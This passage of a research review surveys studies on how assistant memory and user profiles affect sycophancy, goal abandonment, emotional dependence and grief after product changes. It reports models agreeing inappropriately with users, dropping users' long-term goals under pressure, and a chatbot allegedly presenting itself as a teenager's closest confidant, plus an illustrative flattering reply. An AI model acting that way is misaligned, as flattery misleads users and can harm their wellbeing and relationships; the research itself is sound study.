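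The result was different for political questions. When two of the models explained government policies, students found the explanations closer to their own views only if the model could work out those views from their conversations. A model needs to know something about users to adopt their politics, though it may not need to in order to flatter them.

The models in this study judged strangers' dilemmas, not the students' own. A model might have read two weeks of questions about statistics homework before it judged a stranger's quarrel over dinner. A real user's memory would often include the user's version of the quarrel, which could make the model even more agreeable. That memory could also show that the user had done the same thing twice before. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't give outsiders access to their products' memory for this kind of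 test.

### The right person's profile

Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The Meta researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and classified the claim in each one. They then tested 14 models with different combinations of a one-paragraph user profile and a long earlier conversation.

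A profile of the user placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the profile format alone doesn't explain the increase. Long conversations about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. Conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user.

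The small decrease after technical conversations conflicts with the increases that Jain and colleagues found after conversations unrelated to the user. The two studies used different filler and mostly different models. Chatty filler written by ChatGPT may encourage agreeable answers in a way that a series of mathematics problems does not.

The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.9 points after a technical conversation and 1.8 after a personal one, perhaps because the personal conversation already contained much of the same information. In a new chat, however, the software usually adds the user's own details just before the first question, which is close to the condition with the largest effect.

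All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when they had the user's profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was about 7 points for both medium-stakes and high-stakes claims, so higher stakes did not reduce the profile's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to tempt models into agreeing, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Still, the comparison between the user's own profile and a stranger's is good evidence that personal information can itself make a model too agreeable.

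### How memory loses a correction

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, use the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where an assistant follows a user's past beliefs or preferences when it should follow the evidence or the needs of the present task. Suppose a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Weeks later, the user asks whether this is true, and the assistant finds the remark in its memory and says yes. Unlike in ordinary sycophancy, where the user states an opinion in the current conversation, the user may have forgotten ever expressing one.

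Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST, a fixed set of test questions, to measure this in the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In its standard conversations, a simulated user asserts something mistaken and sticks to it while a simulated assistant politely corrects it. A model later answers a multiple-choice question on the same point. The main score is:

sycophancy rate = answers that switch from correct to the user's mistaken option ÷ answers that were correct without any history

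On questions about everyday morals, GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 5.7% when it could read the whole earlier conversation. The rate was 41.2% with memories from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Sycophancy was much lower on questions about science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 stayed below 5% with every system. The models seem to have relied on their own scientific knowledge more than on their own moral judgments.

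The extraction step, in which software picks out what to save, explains much of the difference. Mem0 saves mostly what the user said, so it keeps the user's opinion but loses the assistant's objection. Its rate was almost the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or firmly criticised it (42.1%). Zep keeps more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had been critical. When the user eventually admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the admission came from the user and so was saved.

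How the software presents memories to the model also affects sycophancy. The sycophancy rate on moral questions was 12.6% when the researchers gave models the full conversation with a minimal instruction, and 21.4% when they presented the same conversation as memory. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that instructions about personal information can have an effect of their own.

The researchers tried three changes to Mem0 and checked whether it could still recall facts from long conversations:

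| GPT-5.2 with Mem0 | Unchanged | Warning that memories may be mistaken | Assistant's side included | Written summary instead of snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on moral questions | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Sycophancy on science questions | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Correct answers about past conversations | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

The summary did best and did not reduce recall. But the researchers had no method for updating it, so old and new facts would accumulate over months of use. If the woman who sleeps badly went back to evening coffee in January, the summary might contain both that she gave it up and that she drinks it. When the researchers included the assistant's side of the conversation, Mem0 often combined the user's mistake and the assistant's correction into one muddled opinion and recorded it as the user's.

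MIST also tested cases where the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong. In those cases, memories from Mem0 turned 87% of the wrong moral answers into correct ones. A designer therefore wouldn't simply want models to ignore memory, because the deference that leads them to repeat a user's mistakes also leads them to adopt the user's sound judgments.

### True memories and outdated ones

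Stored memories can make a model's answers worse even when they are accurate and relevant. *Memadapter* (2026) describes a test that used only such memories, with questions from three existing benchmarks. Overall accuracy fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that had been correct, 19.4% became wrong, all of them in the direction of the memory. These benchmarks are designed to elicit mistakes, so the fall would be smaller in ordinary use. But a true fact about a user can still be the wrong basis for an answer. For example, a user may love one laptop when another would suit the job better.

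MemSyco-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, contains cases of this kind. It tests whether a model can keep a user's opinions out of factual questions, recognize when a preference doesn't apply to the current task, and put evidence above a remembered preference. A model could easily pass these tests by ignoring every memory, so the benchmark also tests whether it can follow changes in a user's preferences and use valid ones to give better recommendations.

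Xiang and colleagues ran it with seven memory systems and two models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with it, depending on the memory system. Giving the model the entire past dialogue lowered its accuracy about as much, to 62%. In MIST, however, providing the whole conversation did little harm. MIST's standard conversations included the assistant's corrections, which may account for the difference.

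With three of the systems and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, more than 60% of the errors came after the software had found the relevant memory. Changed preferences were especially difficult. A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in nearly all cases, but the model answered only about a quarter of them correctly. With Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both. Extra memories can therefore make an assistant less likely to answer according to its user's current preferences.

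Warning DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate helped in some cases where memory conflicted with evidence, but it made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using memories that should have shaped its recommendations. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average score regardless of how it received the user's history. General caution thus removes some of memory's benefits along with its harms, and designers need a way to decide which memories to use for each question.

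### A warmer answer that drops the goal

An assistant can, in principle, become warmer without giving up its judgment. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured affective alignment (the emotional side of an answer, such as sympathy and tactful phrasing) separately from epistemic independence (a model's tendency to hold a view the user doesn't share). The study compared answers from nine models with and without an invented profile of the user's age, work, education and personality, and used another model to judge each pair.

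On personal advice questions, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's way of seeing the problem in only 27%. When models judged who was at fault in a conflict, personalized answers were again more sympathetic but did not assign blame differently. In debates, personalized answers were more open to the user's position in about 70% of pairs.

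The researchers attribute this to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses them to get along. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. For the advice questions, the researchers removed the user's backstory, so a model without the personal description saw only the question and had little to base a challenge on. In the debates, the user openly agreed or disagreed with the model, and this pressure may matter more than the model's role.

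The finding about blame also seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who used dilemmas from the same forum and found large increases in sycophancy. The instructions may again explain the difference, since Kelley and Riedl did not tell models what to do with the personal description, while Jain and colleagues included a request to personalize with their memory profiles.

Their most relevant test for an assistant with long-term users is GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with what they want to do now. One copy of a model argued for the goal over ten rounds while another, playing the user, argued for the immediate preference. The copy arguing for the goal gave in increasingly often as the rounds went on. A description of the user did not by itself make it give in more often, but it did so significantly more often when the simulated user argued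 from personal experience. The researchers ran this part with only one model, Qwen3 235B.

The woman who sleeps badly could easily have such a conversation. Suppose she tells her assistant that she won't restart the sleep diary because it makes her think about sleep more. The assistant could reply that she has been through a great deal since September, that she has already given up coffee for nothing, and that she knows best what she needs, so she should let the diary go. Every detail is accurate, and she would probably feel understood. But the diary was a task she had taken on to reach her goal of sleeping through the night, and the assistant has suggested nothing to replace it.

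The same memories could support a different reply. The assistant could say that it makes sense to dislike the diary, ask whether writing down only the time she wakes would bother her less, and suggest showing those notes to a doctor. Her objection may be sound, and a good therapist might also drop the diary, but would then look for another way to reach the goal.

The danger is greater with her sister, because the assistant has heard only one side. If it tells the woman that her sister's silence is unfair, it strengthens her bond with the assistant for the evening, but it also gives her another reason not to send the letter, even though her other goal is to be on speaking terms with her sister.

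### Support after a crisis

Most of these tests cover one answer at a time, but good support also depends on timing. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied timing by simulating long relationships between users and an assistant with memory. They used chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months, and varied tone and health knowledge to create 1,584 simulated users. They ran each simulated user through three kinds of crisis, with three versions of what happened next, for a total of 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each.

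For the first 30 sessions, the simulated user talked about everyday life and the assistant saved what it learned. The researchers then inserted a scripted crisis, in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, an urge to self-harm or severe anxiety. In one version, the user never mentioned the crisis again. In another, the user returned to it up to three times and was recovering, stuck, torn between hope and despair, or claiming to be fine while showing signs of distress. A third version, the control, had no crisis.

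To judge the assistant's timing, the researchers worked with three mental health professionals to develop a framework called CARE. It follows the user through four states: acute crisis, settling, openness to next steps, and rebuilding a routine. It also sorts advice into immediate calming, connection to continuing support, and long-term habits. Advice is premature if it runs ahead of the user's state, unless the user asked for it or safety requires it. For example, an assistant might recommend a long-term exercise routine to someone whose panic has just subsided. Advice lags if the assistant is still offering breathing exercises when the user wants to plan for next month.

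About 21% of the assistant's advice was premature when the user never brought up the crisis again, and 15% when they did. Premature advice was also about three times as common after a crisis as in comparable calm stretches of the same conversations (7.4% against 2.3%), so a general tendency to advise too early doesn't fully explain it. It was most common with users who were stuck (18%, against 10% for those who were recovering). The assistant apparently kept proposing next steps to people who had shown no readiness for them. Users who talked about the crisis again gave the assistant more recent evidence of how they were, which may be why its timing improved.

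The assistant rarely said anything clearly harmful. Fewer than 2% of sessions contained behaviour that the clinicians considered unproductive, and 69% contained at least one thing they recommended, such as encouraging the user to involve other people. The larger problem was missing support. When the user didn't return to the crisis, expected support was missing in 83% of sessions for anxiety, 61% for self-harm and 59% for suicidal thoughts. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan what to do next. When users did return to the crisis, the rates of missing support fell to 67%, 38% and 31%.

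Following up and planning are part of the shared work of an alliance, and one would expect memory to help most with these tasks. Min and colleagues don't conclude that an assistant should always raise a past crisis, since an uninvited reminder can hurt. Because the assistant had memory in every simulation, the results show that having the user's history was not enough to prevent bad timing, but they can't show that memory caused it.

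The users were also simulated, so the study is better evidence of what this assistant did than of what would have helped a person. A small language model played every user, and the researchers wrote the crises and chose how often each kind of recovery occurred. Human reviewers found the simulated messages as true to the users' profiles as real ones (88% for both), but this check covered five people's data and can't show how those people would behave in despair. Language models also did most of the scoring. The assistant ran on Gemma 4, an openly available model, with a memory system imitating those in consumer products.

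### Three weeks of agreement

Tests of a model's answers don't show whether sycophancy affects people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people on how agreeable AI advice affects their other relationships. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The AI kept no memory between conversations, so the study tested the effect of agreement without memory.

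People felt better understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 with the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. The researchers think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. A statistical analysis supports this explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign that standard.

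A difference of 0.19 points is small. The researchers also chose topics on which users might be about to do something unwise, and used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral AI's answers. An ordinary assistant probably falls between the neutral and sycophantic versions. The sycophantic AI did not improve people's general emotional well-being any more than the others did, so the pleasant conversations had no lasting benefit to offset the downside.

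Two of the shorter studies are relevant to the unsent letter. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, but they were measured after one conversation, and the woman has had nine. In the other study, 500 people tried all three styles of AI, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

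Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that memory could strengthen these effects, because an assistant that already knows the user can make them feel understood with even less effort. No study here has tested the whole sequence, in which stored memories make answers more agreeable and those answers then change relationships. In the memory-on/memory-off trials, people whose assistant had memory did not feel closer to it, which is evidence against a strong effect in the first weeks. But feeling understood is part of the bond, and these users felt most understood by the AI that was least likely to tell them they were wrong.

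## What is seen among people who use assistants that remember

In most of the trials so far, researchers paid people to keep talking to an assistant. Ordinary users come back because they want to, sometimes for years, and may bring up troubles that no researcher would assign. Studies of these users are closer to real life than the trials, but none assigned memory at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of an assistant's memory from the effects of its manner, the user's circumstances and the hours they spend with it.

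### Ten sessions with the same agent

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of memory over time, and one of the smallest. In it, 24 university students talked to a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. InteLLA searched earlier conversations for relevant fragments at every turn, and it opened each new session by referring to an earlier one. After each session, the students rated on seven-point scales how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were with self-disclosure, how well it remembered them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it.

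The researchers analysed these ratings with a lagged model, which tests whether one rating predicts another a session later. For memory and self-disclosure, it reads:

disclosure next session = student's baseline + β × felt memory now + ρ × disclosure now + γ × session number + remainder

As in the within-patient studies of therapy, stable differences between people can't explain the link. The model also controls for how comfortable the student already was and any steady trend over the ten sessions.

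The estimate of β was 0.165. If a student rated InteLLA's memory one point higher than usual, their comfort with self-disclosure was about a sixth of a point higher in the next session. Students also enjoyed sessions more when they felt more comfortable disclosing things, by 0.497 points for each point of comfort. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link between memory and later enjoyment:

0.165 × 0.497 ≈ 0.082

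The confidence interval runs from 0.029 to 0.155. Apart from this route through disclosure, felt memory had almost no connection with later enjoyment (0.005). Sumida and colleagues conclude that memory helps mainly by encouraging people to open up. The order of events gives some support to the link from felt memory to disclosure, but not to the link from disclosure to enjoyment, because students rated those two after the same session. They may have felt comfortable because they were enjoying themselves.

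There were also links in the other direction. Students felt better remembered in a session if, in the previous one, they had particularly enjoyed themselves (0.343), found InteLLA familiar (0.290) or felt comfortable disclosing things (0.268). All three estimates are larger than the one for memory's effect on disclosure. InteLLA used the same memory system throughout, so the students' impression of its memory depended partly on how much they already liked it. That impression did not improve over the ten sessions, although InteLLA had more to remember each time.

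The questionnaire may explain part of this. Its two questions about memory were whether InteLLA remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student. Feeling understood is part of the bond, so the study may partly show that people disclose more to an agent they feel close to, which is less surprising.

The smaller study had no group of students whose agent forgot everything, which would have helped to separate what the agent remembered from what students felt it remembered. Google DeepMind's trial had such a group, and it found that memory increased the number of disclosures by about 10%, just short of statistical significance. The two studies' results point in the same direction, but the link in the smaller study is one of 20 that the researchers tested, and it comes from two dozen students who all talked to the same agent.

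### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI can observe far more people, though in less detail. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness, affection or pet names, without any human reading them. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

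Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A given sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Heavy users showed the signs more often than a random sample of voice users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did had more emotional conversations.

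The researchers followed heavy users for up to three months. For most, emotional signs stayed about as frequent or became rarer, while a minority showed them increasingly often. The company's data can't show whether the model or something else in the users' lives caused these changes. The declines may also be less reassuring than they look, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. For some, that day may have fallen in a bad week, and conversations tend to become calmer after a bad week whatever the assistant does.

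ChatGPT's voice mode could use memory, but the researchers did not compare users with and without memory. Their closest comparison was between people who had and had not written custom instructions, a standing text that describes the user and how ChatGPT should reply. Emotional signs were about equally common in both groups. This suggests that stored personal information doesn't by itself make conversations emotional, but the evidence is weak because users choose whether to write such instructions and because the text doesn't grow with every conversation as memory does.

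### What ChatGPT stored about 80 users

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had requested under this law and donated to research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT initiated the rest. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, but hardly enough to change the overall result. When the finding spread on social media as proof that ChatGPT secretly profiles every user, Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026)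 pointed out that the absence of a request doesn't mean users had no control over what ChatGPT remembered.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological content. The table lists the most common kinds, with paraphrased examples. An entry can contain more than one kind.

| Kind of content | Share of psychological entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desires (including preferences and goals) | 73% | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
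| Intentions | 16% | Wants to work on self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | Feels lonely at times despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs | 11% | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short |

"Psychological" is a broad label here, since a simple preference counts as a desire. Most of these entries are close to what Bordin called goals and tasks. ChatGPT stored far more about what people wanted to do than about how they felt, and information about what they want to do is roughly what an assistant needs to support their work. The last example in the table is more worrying, because it treats a user's reliance on ChatGPT as one more fact to use in later answers. An assistant could respond to such a note by helping the user find a cheap clinic, or by giving more medical advice.

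Another language model, GPT-4o, rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from what users had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may be correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked.

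These entries come from ChatGPT's older list of separate memories, so the proportions may differ in the summary since introduced for many users. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stored, not how it used the entries or how the users fared. Their study therefore shows that ChatGPT stores material that could support a bond, but not whether any users formed one.

### Personalization and trust

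Surveys can at least measure what users think of a personalized assistant. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. They estimated how strongly people's views of a chatbot were related to their trust in it, the benefits they saw in it and how often they used it. Each estimate is on a scale where 0 means no relationship.

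Users who found the chatbot more personalized trusted it more (0.261), but a sense of privacy was a much stronger predictor of trust (0.486). A humanlike manner was a weaker predictor than either (0.153). An assistant needs to keep information about its users to personalize its answers, but keeping it may make them feel less private.

Personalization was linked to frequent use in two ways, through trust and through perceived benefits. The published estimates show how much each contributes:

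through trust: 0.261 × 0.348 ≈ 0.091

through benefits: 0.312 × 0.476 ≈ 0.149

Benefits, such as having help at any hour, account for more than 60% of the link between personalization and people returning to the chatbot. If these estimates are causal, personalization brings people back more because they find the chatbot useful than because they trust it. That would help a designer who wants memory to support the work without strengthening the user's bond with the assistant.

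But the survey can't establish causes. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and people who trust a chatbot may also credit it with knowing them well, as InteLLA's users apparently did. The researchers excluded people who had never used a chatbot for emotional support, and the remaining sample probably included fewer people who had tried it once and disliked it than satisfied users. The link between personalization and trust was strong in France, Germany and the Netherlands but not significant in Britain and the United States, so it may not hold everywhere.

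### From tasks to emotional support

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually start getting emotional support from AI by accident. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and mentions how angry he is with his colleague. The assistant replies with sympathy, and he is surprised by how much better he feels. The next time he is upset, he is a little more likely to turn to the assistant and a little less likely to call a friend. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar choices more likely later.

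There is good evidence that people commonly use general assistants for emotional support. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for it, and company reports that put it at about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which they also cite, analyzes a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had apparently not been looking for one. But because the community is made up of people who ended up with an AI partner, the analysis can't show how often asking for help with a tense email leads to such a relationship.

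The best evidence for path dependence comes from the month-long randomized trial by MIT and OpenAI. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who talked to ChatGPT about personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

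The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the season or the novelty of the study can't easily explain the difference. Personal conversations with an AI probably make people more willing to have another. It is less clear whether they then talk less to their friends, since people don't always act on a stated preference. In the same trial, participants assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who chose their own. People's preferences about whom to confide in can evidently shift without much attachment.

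OpenAI's platform data don't show a general drift from ordinary to emotional use. Signs of emotion did not become more frequent among most heavy users. Some of these users may have drifted before OpenAI began tracking them. The drift may also be real but soon level off, so that people come to confide in an assistant only occasionally.

Shi and colleagues include memory among the features that strengthen the pull of AI, but the trial can't test this because memory was available in all its versions of ChatGPT. Their suggestion is still plausible. The woman who sleeps badly would need twenty minutes to explain the quarrel with her sister to a friend who hadn't heard about it, but her assistant already has the story. Each evening she confides in the assistant makes the next conversation with it easier and leaves her with more to explain to the friend.

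### When an assistant forgets or changes

Sudden changes to a product can be natural experiments. Users don't decide when a company changes its software, so their moods can't explain the timing. If distress rises on the day of the change, the change is the likely cause.

The smallest change of this kind is a lapse of memory. One student told the researchers that InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated its questions. From then on, the student treated the sessions "more as speaking practice" than as a relationship. In Bordin's terms, this rupture ended the bond but left a task in place, which might be no great loss for a practical assistant. Students' ratings of InteLLA's memory fell sharply in 24 of 202 transitions between sessions and later returned to their earlier level in 16 of those cases, which suggests that students forgave most lapses, real or imagined.

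Larger changes have provoked much stronger reactions. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role play from its companion app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. Replika users in their surveys felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. These were active users, though, and the 101 people in the survey on closeness were volunteers from Reddit groups devoted to Replika.

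De Freitas later compared this event with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article in Harvard's newspaper (Boles, 2026), reports that the team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Of the posts that expressed loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika community and about 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

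The GPT-4o protests were about more than attachment. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, such as creative projects that relied on its style. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. The posts help explain why some people protested, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't be used to estimate how many users felt the same.

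Both updates changed how the software behaved but not what it had stored about its users. People still wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought changes in someone's moral character or personality disrupted identity more than changes in memories did. This fits Kirk's trial, where a friendly manner affected attachment much more than memory did. The protests are therefore better evidence that people become attached to an assistant's manner than that its memory makes them attached.

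Memory may still help people keep a companion they already have. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combines interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes how users try to preserve a companion after an update by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another service. These users seem to use stored text to rebuild a personality they miss. This doesn't always work. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, one user grieves because the companions "are nothing like themselves on GPT-5".

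To find out whether such reactions are typical, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, analysed 30 disruptions together, across 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. Unaffected communities help to account for other events at the time. Signs of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts rose immediately after the disruptions. The increases were generally larger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

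However, Do and colleagues chose the events partly by their outcome. A change counted as a disruption only if users lost access to a companion entirely or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly. The study therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded, so the average reaction to a change is probably milder than it suggests. All the Reddit studies also count posts rather than people. After an unpopular update, upset users write more and contented ones have no reason to write, so the share of negative posts can double even if few people feel worse than before.

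### Allegations about deaths

The most serious claims about AI and dependence concern individual deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues cite his family's testimony to the US Senate that the chatbot gradually presented itself as his closest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. The testimony is an allegation and does not establish what caused his death.

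Chat records can show what a model wrote, but they can't easily show what memory contributed. A model can write that it knows someone deeply after one long conversation, or with no basis at all, and in Kirk's trial a friendly manner alone made people feel better remembered. To show that memory mattered, an investigator would need to know which stored entries the software had added before the harmful replies, and whether the model would have answered differently without them. Even that comparison, with memory on and off in a single case, would not show how different answers would have affected the boy.

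After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and strong legal and regulatory pressure, the companion platform Character.AI decided in late 2025 to end open-ended conversations for minors. Do and colleagues include this among the disruptions they study, and note that some users were very distressed to lose access. A measure that protects people from harmful attachment can therefore hurt some of those who are already attached.

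### Why these findings look worse than the trials

In the randomized trials, memory had little detectable effect on attachment. Observers of ordinary users describe grief, dependence and deaths. The trial results and these reports can both be accurate because they cover different people, products and lengths of time.

People who choose an AI companion often already have a reason to feel bad. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Many AI companion users interviewed for the study said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Researchers can match users with similar people who don't use a companion, but earlier posts may not reveal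 a recent breakup.

Strong attachment also seems to be rare. In a British and American survey reported in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond with an AI, the highest rate of any age group.

A trial that compares averages can easily miss harm to a small minority. Suppose memory raises separation distress by 30 points out of 100 in one user out of every hundred and has no effect on the others. The average rises by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error for memory's effect in Kirk's trial, which was probably about 2.4 points. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so the same effect would harm more than 4 million people. Nobody has shown that memory does this, but the trials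 can't rule it out, and a few thousand desperate posts are consistent with their results.

The time people spend with the AI differs just as much. Participants in Kirk's trial talked to the AI for at most three hours and twenty minutes over four weeks, and those in the DeepMind trial for at most an hour and forty minutes. A devoted user can spend that long with a companion in a weekend. If memory only matters once the assistant has stored more about a user than their friends know, a month of short assigned conversations is too little to reveal its effect.

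The products differ too. Replika's makers advertised it as a companion who cares, and it combined memory with affection and, for paying users, romance. GPT-4o was a general assistant, but many users valued its warmth. Their grief shows that people can become deeply attached to software that remembers them, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that keeps track of a sleep diary and doesn't tell users it missed them.

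## Arguments for building alliance, arguments for limiting it, and the rules in force

No trial has followed users of assistants with and without memory for longer than a month, so designers, critics and legislators have had to take positions based on little evidence. Some designers of mental health tools want memory to provide continuity of care. Critics of general assistants see memory as one way companies keep people talking. A designer could also use memory to track a user's goals without trying to win the user's affection.

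### Memory as continuity of care

*From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (Jewell, 2026) gives the most developed argument for memory in mental health tools. It starts with how clinicians use their notes. A therapist remembers last month's session mainly to judge whether the patient is improving, rather than to sound familiar. Two people may report the same moderate stress this week, though one was much worse a month ago and the other has been getting worse since then. They need different responses, and a program that knows only about this week can't tell them apart.

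Jewell calls this use of memory therapeutic continuity. Most current products instead use memory for personalization, which aims to make users feel understood and keep them engaged. A program may record that a man often talks about stress at work but not whether the stress has grown since the spring. Satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal this omission, because they measure how the conversations feel to him.

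The article divides memory into four types. The table applies them to the woman who sleeps badly.

| Type of memory | What it holds | Her case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Dated events | The quarrel with her sister | The program brings up something old, irrelevant or painful |
| Pattern | Recurring habits of thought, feeling and behaviour | She may withdraw from people when she feels criticised | The program sees a pattern that isn't there, or reinforces an unhelpful story she tells about herself |
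| Semantic | Lasting background facts | Her father needs care | The facts are out of date |
| State-responsive | Her condition in the present conversation | She sounds hopeless tonight | The program misses a crisis, or treats ordinary sadness as one |

Signs of acute danger take priority over everything the program has stored about the past. Pattern memory is the riskiest of the four kinds of memory in ordinary use because it consists of inferences about a person. Jewell would treat a pattern as established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one kind of evidence supports it, and would weaken it when the user behaves differently.

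The argument relies on research into measurement-based care, in which clinicians use questionnaires to track patients' symptoms from session to session. Tracking improves outcomes, reduces dropout and helps clinicians notice when a treatment isn't working. But clinicians can change the treatment when the scores get worse, whereas a chatbot may have no other treatment to offer. Notes that a language model extracts from conversation are also probably a poorer guide than regular questionnaires.

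Jewell acknowledges that nobody has tested whether organising memory in this way leads to better results. The only worked example is Yuna, a workplace mental health program. Three of the six people who wrote the article work for Yuna. The other three, including Jewell, work for Fit Minded, a company that Yuna paid to serve as its scientific team. The article discloses these ties and presents Yuna as an illustration, not as evidence.

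Even if the framework works, it supports only part of an alliance. Nearly everything Jewell wants a program to remember would help with what Bordin called goals and tasks, and Jewell denies that memory can replace the therapeutic relationship. A designer could adopt all four types of memory in a program that never claims to care about anyone. The framework also requires clinicians to keep reviewing how the program identifies patterns and risks. A general assistant that someone uses for support may have no such oversight.

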